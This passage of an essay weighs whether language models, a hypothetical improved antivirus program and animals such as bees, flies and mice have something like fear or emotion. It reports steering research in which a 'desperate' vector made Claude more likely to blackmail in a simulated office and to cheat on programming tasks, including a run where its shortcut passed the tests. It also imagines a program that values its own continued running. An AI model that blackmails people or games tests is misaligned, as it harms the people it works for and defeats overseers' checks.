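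Zare (2026) says in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the relevant kind of change over time does not occur within the computation of a single token, but can occur when the model's outputs and their results become part of its next input. Goldenberg and Gross allow that a collective emotion can be spread across the members of a group. If so, it is hard to see why an emotion could not be spread across many tokens.

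They are still right that the evidence has a gap. The steering experiments measured what the model chose and wrote, but did not show that its attention narrowed or that it decided sooner. The researchers also kept adding the vector throughout the blackmail runs, so we cannot tell from them whether the model would have sustained the state by itself.

During an unsteered programming run, the model's "desperate" signal rose as its attempts failed, was high when it considered cheating, and fell once its shortcut passed the tests. This is slight evidence of something like an emotional episode with a beginning and an end, though each rise could also have been a fresh reaction to the latest failure. Researchers could test which explanation is right by measuring the model's attention and the length of its reasoning during an unrelated task immediately after the failures.

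### Zare on emotions and character

Zare is more willing than Goldenberg and Gross to say that language models have something emotional. She thinks current models have "a limited but genuine form" of emotional organisation, which she defines as a set of internal states that represent how good or bad things are and influence processes such as attention, memory or action.

She assesses the evidence by standards that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a language model represents beliefs. The strongest evidence meets the standard of use, since changing the vectors changes what the model does. Similar emotions have similar vectors, which is some evidence of coherence, but researchers have not systematically tested whether rewording a situation leaves the signals unchanged. They also have not shown that one method of reading the signals works across different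 subjects.

The remaining standard, accuracy, has no direct equivalent for emotions, because fear can't be true or false the way a belief can, only appropriate or inappropriate. The Tylenol experiment comes close to testing whether the "afraid" signal is appropriate, since it would be inappropriate for the signal to be higher for a safe dose than for a lethal one.

Zare sets three further conditions for emotional character, by which she means stable dispositions such as courage, rather than for having any emotion at all:

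- **Regulatory embodiment.** The system must monitor and control something that it needs in order to keep working, such as its battery or its computing capacity.
- **Temporal continuity.** Its past emotional episodes must change how it responds later, which requires more than being able to look them up in a log.
- **An integrated self-model.** It must represent itself in a way that connects its history to lasting values.

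Gratitude shows why continuity matters. A model can produce a grateful reply because the conversation contains a favour, but a grateful person may remember the favour years later and still feel indebted. A program that retrieves a note about the favour from a database can mention it again, but the favour may not have changed the program's priorities.

The condition about embodiment resembles Man and Damasio's proposal for machines with something to lose, but Zare does not require a soft robot. A limit on computing time could be enough if it really constrained what the system could do. In one programming session, the "desperate" signal in Claude rose when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish. This looks a little like worry about a shrinking resource, but the model might have reacted the same way if it had been falsely told it was running out.

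Zare proposes testing the difference by comparing an agent whose budget runs out with one that only reads that its budget is running out. If the real shortage reorganised the agent's planning in a way that the description did not, the shortage would be more than another piece of text to the agent. She concedes that without such evidence, the vectors might influence a model only because concepts of emotion help it predict human writing.

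### What a danger classifier could also do

Many of the results would not require anything like fear. A classifier could sort stories by emotion, as Barenholtz's word averages did. A program could also reproduce the main Tylenol result by comparing the stated dose with a safe maximum and giving a higher danger score as the dose rose, even if the user sounded cheerful. The Tylenol experiment rules out simple matching of emotional words, but recognising that an overdose is dangerous is still threat detection.

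Even causal influence does not by itself show that an internal state is an emotion. An engineer could steer an antivirus program by adding 50 points to the heuristic weight of every file. The program would quarantine more files, but this would only show that it used the weight.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same "desperate" vector in Claude increased both blackmail in a simulated office and cheating in programming tasks, two situations with little in common. A mere danger classifier could not produce this range of effects. An antivirus program's danger score, for example, could make it cheat at programming only if someone connected the score to a system that wrote programs. In Claude, these connections formed during training, without an engineer wiring the vector to each behaviour. This is closer to what Adolphs describes in animals, where one internal state affects many kinds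 of behaviour.

The evidence linking these effects to detecting danger is less complete. The largest effects on blackmail and cheating came from "desperate" and "calm", while the Tylenol experiments measured "afraid", "terrified" and "calm". Only "calm" clearly connects the two sets of results, since its signal fell as the dose became more dangerous and subtracting it made blackmail and cheating more common. Another experiment would have to show whether reading about an overdose lowers "calm" enough, and for long enough, to change how the model handles its next task.

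## One threat detector, improved step by step

The antivirus program is not afraid under any of the five positions, but a few improvements to the program would end that agreement. In the following invented example, which uses arbitrary numbers, the programmers add one ability at a time, and at each step some theorists have more reason to call the result an emotion.

### Step 1: a threat level that lasts

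The programmers start with a fading threat level like the alert level discussed earlier:

level = 0.9 × previous level + new signal.

One detection of size 1 raises the level from 0 to 1, and ten steps later the level is still 0.35. If a second detection of the same size comes five steps after the first, it raises the level from 0.59 to 1.59.

The level also has to change something. Suppose the program normally quarantines files whose heuristic weight is above 50, and lowers this threshold by 10 points for each unit of the level. A file with a weight of 38 gets through just after the first detection, when the threshold is 40. Just after the second, the threshold is 34.1, so the program quarantines the same file. It would still quarantine the file two steps later, but not three steps later.

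Paul and Mendl describe a similar process in animals, in which each short-lived emotion slightly shifts the animal's longer-lasting mood, and the mood then acts as a prior expectation of how good or bad events will be. This helps the animal if dangerous places tend to stay dangerous for a while. The threat level has much the same function in the program, so if it resembles any affective state, it is closer to a mood than a fright.

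Hardly anyone would call this level an emotion yet. It persists and varies in strength, but Adolphs and Andler expect an emotion to have most of the properties on their list. This level responds only to alarms about files, changes only one threshold, and interrupts nothing. It involves no judgement about anything the program values, and the program has nothing at stake. LeDoux would add that we have no reason to think the program feels it.

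### Step 2: many causes and many effects

In the second version, failed logins, strange network traffic, sudden changes to hundreds of documents and warnings from other computers all raise the same level. As the level rises, the program scans more strictly, stops trusting other machines on the network, brings the next backup forward and postpones routine jobs such as indexing. Above 3, it disconnects the computer from the network.

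Adolphs and Andler would now have a good case for calling the level a functional emotion, because it persists, comes in degrees, has many causes and changes much of what the computer does. Simon could agree because a threat now interrupts jobs that serve other needs. In Sloman's terms, the program has an alarm mechanism.

Other theorists would not be persuaded. LeDoux would regard the level as at most a machine's version of a defensive survival circuit. A judgement theorist could say that it measures danger without representing what is in danger, and Damasio could say that the program still has nothing to lose. The level meets Scarantino's definition of basic fear only in part. It puts avoiding danger ahead of other activities, but it did not evolve, and the program has little flexibility in how it avoids the danger.

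### Step 3: its own running as a goal

Next, the programmers assign a value of 200 to the program's own continued running, which the program weighs against its other goals. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of disabling the program, and disconnecting from the network would prevent this. The expected loss from staying connected is 20. If disconnecting would cut off a video call with a value of 30, the program stays connected. If the chance of being disabled rises to 20%, the expected loss is 40, and the program disconnects.

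This step matters most to the judgement theory. The program now represents a possible event, how bad it would be, what it would be bad for, and how likely it is. These are rough substitutes for the four beliefs that fear might require. Someone who accepts that a program can value its own running could say that this one judges itself to be in danger and is therefore afraid. Someone else could reply that storing the number 200 doesn't amount to valuing something, just as storing the word "malicious" doesn't amount to having a concept of harm.

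People who think an emotion requires something to be at stake may disagree about this program. A functionalist may accept the goal as a stake because it governs what the program does. Man and Damasio would not, because the programmers could change the 200 to 0 without making the program any worse off.

### Step 4: a report of its own state

Finally, the program records its own threat level, what raised it and how its behaviour has changed as a result, and it uses this record in its decisions. For example, if one faulty network sensor has kept the level high for an hour, the program can detect this and ignore the sensor. It can also display the message "My threat level is 1.59, and I am blocking files I would normally open."

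This message would change if the level it describes changed, unlike a typed-in "I am frightened". But a fuel gauge also accurately reports a state of the car, and no one takes that as evidence that the car feels hungry.

Sloman would say that the program now has a simple meta-management layer, so it could have the kind of emotion that disrupts a system's control of its own attention. This step also matters to LeDoux and Brown, because their theory requires a representation of one's own state. They could still deny that the program is afraid, since it has no rich memory of itself. If programmers added that memory, LeDoux and Brown would have to accept that the program feels fear or explain what a brain provides that the program lacks. Panksepp and Damasio could still deny the feeling, because they trace feeling to older brain circuits or a living body, which a better self-description does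 not provide.

### Facts and words

LeDoux and Adolphs could inspect the second version together and agree on everything that raises its level, how long the level lasts and what it changes. If they still disagreed about whether to call it fear, they would be disagreeing about the word. Whether a word applies can depend on the definition chosen. Paul and Mendl, like Rolls, define affective states by what an animal will work to get or avoid. If we extended their definition to machines, the third version would probably qualify, since it gives up a video call to avoid being disabled. They deliberately leave open whether such a state is felt.

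Whether the fourth version feels anything is a question of fact, though there is no agreed way to answer it. Whether it has anything at stake is harder to classify. People can agree that the owner could reinstall an identical copy and still disagree about whether deleting the original would be bad for it. More facts about the code would not obviously settle this disagreement, which is about what harm is and not just about the word "emotion".

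We can at least read the program's code to find out whether a single lasting state produces all these effects, whereas researchers who study animals have to run experiments.

### Removing the trigger and changing what it means

The simplest test is to remove the threat and see whether behaviour returns to normal at once. The original antivirus program returns to normal immediately, but the first improved version stays strict for a while. Flies likewise keep away from food after the shadows have stopped. Researchers can also vary the strength of the threat and check whether the response changes with it. These tests rule out a simple all-or-none reflex, but a system could pass both by storing a single number that fades over time. In an animal, the lasting effect might also be dizziness or exhaustion.

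A more revealing experiment keeps the trigger the same and varies the animal's control over it. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of flies in heated boxes. Some flies could turn off the heat by walking, while "yoked" flies had no control over it. The yoked flies later moved more slowly, paused more often and were worse at escaping.

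The threat level in step 1 could not show this difference, because its formula counts detections and takes no account of whether the program's response worked. The experiment therefore distinguishes a count of bad events from something closer to an evaluation of the animal's situation. However, Baciadonna and colleagues note that such effects do not extend to courtship or to walking in the open. The effects are therefore narrower than we would expect from a state that reorganises the whole animal.

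### Shaken honeybees

Anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous information as threatening. Researchers look for a similar tendency in animals with a judgement-bias test, which presents signals between a good one and a bad one, as described earlier. If an unpleasant experience has made the animal more likely to treat these signals as bad, researchers call its response "pessimistic".

Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, gave this test to harnessed honeybees. A bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when it expects sugar. The team paired a 1:9 mixture of two odours with sugar water, and a 9:1 mixture with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. Each bee had six trials with each mixture.

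The team then shook half the bees for 60 seconds on a laboratory mixer, to imitate a predator such as a honey badger breaking into the hive. Within five minutes, they began testing 78 shaken bees and 69 undisturbed bees on the two familiar mixtures and three new ones with proportions of 3:7, 1:1 and 7:3. They gave no sugar or quinine during these tests.

The shaken bees extended their tongues to the good odour about as often as the other bees did, but less often to the bad odour and to the new mixture closest to it. If the effect of shaking did not depend on the odour, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such experiments (p = 0.005). In a separate group of bees, shaking roughly halved the concentration of dopamine in their blood-like fluid and reduced serotonin by about two thirds.

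Bateson and colleagues argue that it would be inconsistent to treat this kind of bias as evidence of anxiety in dogs or rats but not in bees, though they do not claim that the bees felt anxious. Their argument is fair if the evidence is equally good in each case. But the bees' largest change was in their response to the bad odour, which was not ambiguous, and the team reports no significant change for the even mixture. Shaking might have made the bees better at telling the odours apart, in which case they would extend their tongues to the bad odour less often even if they did not expect anything worse.

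### Bees that have to choose

A bee might also fail to respond because it is less motivated to feed. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, tried to rule this out by making bumblebees choose between two chambers. One colour on a screen meant a 50% sugar solution in one chamber, and another colour meant a 30% solution in the other. They then shook 16 trained bees before each test, briefly trapped another 16 under a sponge, and left 16 alone. All the bees saw both colours again, along with three intermediate colours.

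Every bee made a choice, but the stressed bees chose the chamber associated with the better reward less often. The team's statistical model estimates that, at the middle colour, an undisturbed bee had about a 66% chance of choosing that chamber, compared with 31% for a shaken bee and 36% for a trapped one. Stress did not significantly change how fast other bees drank, which is evidence against loss of appetite as the explanation. The stressed bees in the choice test still chose correctly when they saw the two colours they had learned.

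Procenko and colleagues explain the result as a change in what the bees expected. The better reward, a stronger solution, had been available in half of the training trials. The undisturbed bees' choices suggested that they found it 3.6 times as rewarding as the weaker one. If the stressed bees still valued it that much, they behaved as if it would be available only 6% of the time. The team finds the size of this change surprising. The experimenter knew which bees had been stressed during the tests and when analysing the videos, which could have biased the results.

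### What a judgement bias cannot show

A threat detector could show a similar "pessimistic" bias through ordinary arithmetic, just by updating its estimate of how common threats are. Suppose one file in 1,000 is normally malicious, and a new file has features that are five times as common in malicious files as in harmless ones. The probability that it is malicious is about 0.5%, below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the program lets it through. If an attack raises the proportion of malicious files to one in 50, the probability for the same file rises to about 9%, and the program blocks it.

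Paul and Mendl would not see this as a completely different explanation, since they think mood itself works partly like such an estimate. Being shaken also changed how the bees responded to odours or colours, even though it gave them no direct information about either. This simple detector does nothing similar, but the second version of the program comes closer, because a failed login makes it treat files more strictly.

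Some apparent optimism may have a simpler explanation. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, gave some bumblebees an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution and then let them choose among flowers of six colours. These bees visited an ambiguous colour more than the other bees did, but tended to visit a new colour less when it lay beyond the rewarded colour, further from the unrewarded one. General optimism should not reduce visits to that new colour. Animals trained to tell two signals apart often prefer signals shifted away from the bad one, an effect called peak shift, and the drop of sugar seemed to weaken it. In two further experiments without peak shift, the difference between the groups disappeared.

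This is a good reason to test a wider range of signals. However, Strang and Muth counted up to 20 choices per bee, so extra visits to one colour usually meant fewer visits to another. They also did not test stressed bees, so their explanation may not apply to pessimism. The review *The exploration of consciousness in insects* argues more generally against sceptics that explaining bees' choices by motivation just replaces one mental state with another. This answers someone who denies that bees have any internal states, but not someone who accepts that bees have motives and doubts that those motives are emotions.

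People can say how they feel, so researchers can use them to check the test. In *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 516 people judge whether striped patches tilted left or right. One direction was worth a nominal £4 and the other £1, and some patches were so nearly vertical that people could only guess. More anxious people chose the £4 answer slightly less often. Ten extra points on the anxiety questionnaire went with a fall of about three percentage points, while the average difference between men and women was about seven percentage points. Davidson and colleagues conclude that if the link is this weak in people, there is a limit to how much researchers can infer about an animal's emotions from a judgement bias.

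### Making avoidance costly

If an animal will avoid a threat even when that means giving up something it wants, the threat must matter in its decisions. Hermit crabs, for example, tolerate a stronger electric shock before leaving a preferred kind of shell. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested for a similar trade-off by heating some sugar feeders to 55°C.

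The heated feeders always contained a 40% sugar solution. When the unheated feeders contained the same solution, the bees took about 30% of their meals from the heated ones, down from half before the heating. They used the heated feeders more when the unheated ones contained weaker solutions. The bees seemed to rely on the colours and positions they had learned rather than just reacting to the heat on contact, so their brains must have weighed the heat against the sugar.

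Gibbons and colleagues say that this is consistent with pain but does not prove it. The third version of the antivirus program shows why, because it also makes trade-offs when it compares 20 or 40 points with the 30 it assigns to a video call. Such trade-offs show how much weight a system gives to a threat, but not what produces that weight. They do rule out a classifier that always responds the same way when it detects danger.

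### Changing the state directly

The most informative test is to change the internal state without presenting any threat. If an engineer sets the second version's threat level to 2, the program changes its scanning, network trust, backups and scheduling together. No single adjustment would do this in a program with a separate rule for each. Steering a language model is the same kind of test.

Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, did something similar in mice, using light to activate a group of neurons in the hypothalamus while the animals were in their home cages. The mice froze within about half a second. At about five times the light intensity needed for freezing alone, they froze and then ran and jumped wildly. Destroying the neurons weakened the mice's defensive behaviour in several situations, so the neurons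 seem to matter in natural responses too.

A later study, *Ventromedial hypothalamus relays chronic stress inputs and exerts bidirectional regulation on anxiety state and related sympathetic activity*, found that activating the same type of neuron for three minutes raised the heart rate and led to anxiety-like behaviour. One set of neurons can therefore affect both the body and later choices, which is better evidence of a central state than any single response would be.

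Kunwar and colleagues call that state an emotion because the behaviour it causes is scalable, persistent, negative and general. They acknowledge that this depends on accepting those properties as evidence of emotion, which LeDoux would not do. He could describe the same results as the activation of a defensive survival circuit. The experiment shows what the neurons cause, but not whether the mouse feels afraid.

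Drugs are a less precise way to intervene. Crayfish that have received electric shocks avoid light, but according to Baciadonna and colleagues, they stop after a dose of a drug that reduces anxiety in people. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, reviewed many animal experiments and found that drugs that alter mood also shift judgement bias. But antidepressants that act on the adrenergic system made animals more pessimistic, the opposite of what we would expect if the test simply measured mood.

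### The cases compared

The table compares the fourth version of the program with the other cases. The first two criteria come from the list of measurable properties, and each remaining criterion comes from one of the other positions.

| Case | State outlasts its trigger | Many causes and many effects | Interrupts other goals | Judges something it values to be in danger | Has something of its own to lose | Feels fear |
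|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus program | No | Several causes, few effects | Barely | No | No | No evidence |
| Improved detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a stored number counts as valuing | Disputed | No evidence |
| Bacterium | Very briefly | No | No | No | Yes, its life | No evidence |
| Immune system | Yes | Partly | Only in serious illness | No | The person does | No evidence |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Partly shown | Yes, feeding | Unknown | Yes, its life | Unknown |
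| Fear-trained agent | Only through learning | No | No | Only as a lower expected reward | No | No evidence |
| Language model | Not shown beyond nearby text | Yes, under steering | Untested | Disputed | Not shown | Unknown |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, but not with every response to a threat |
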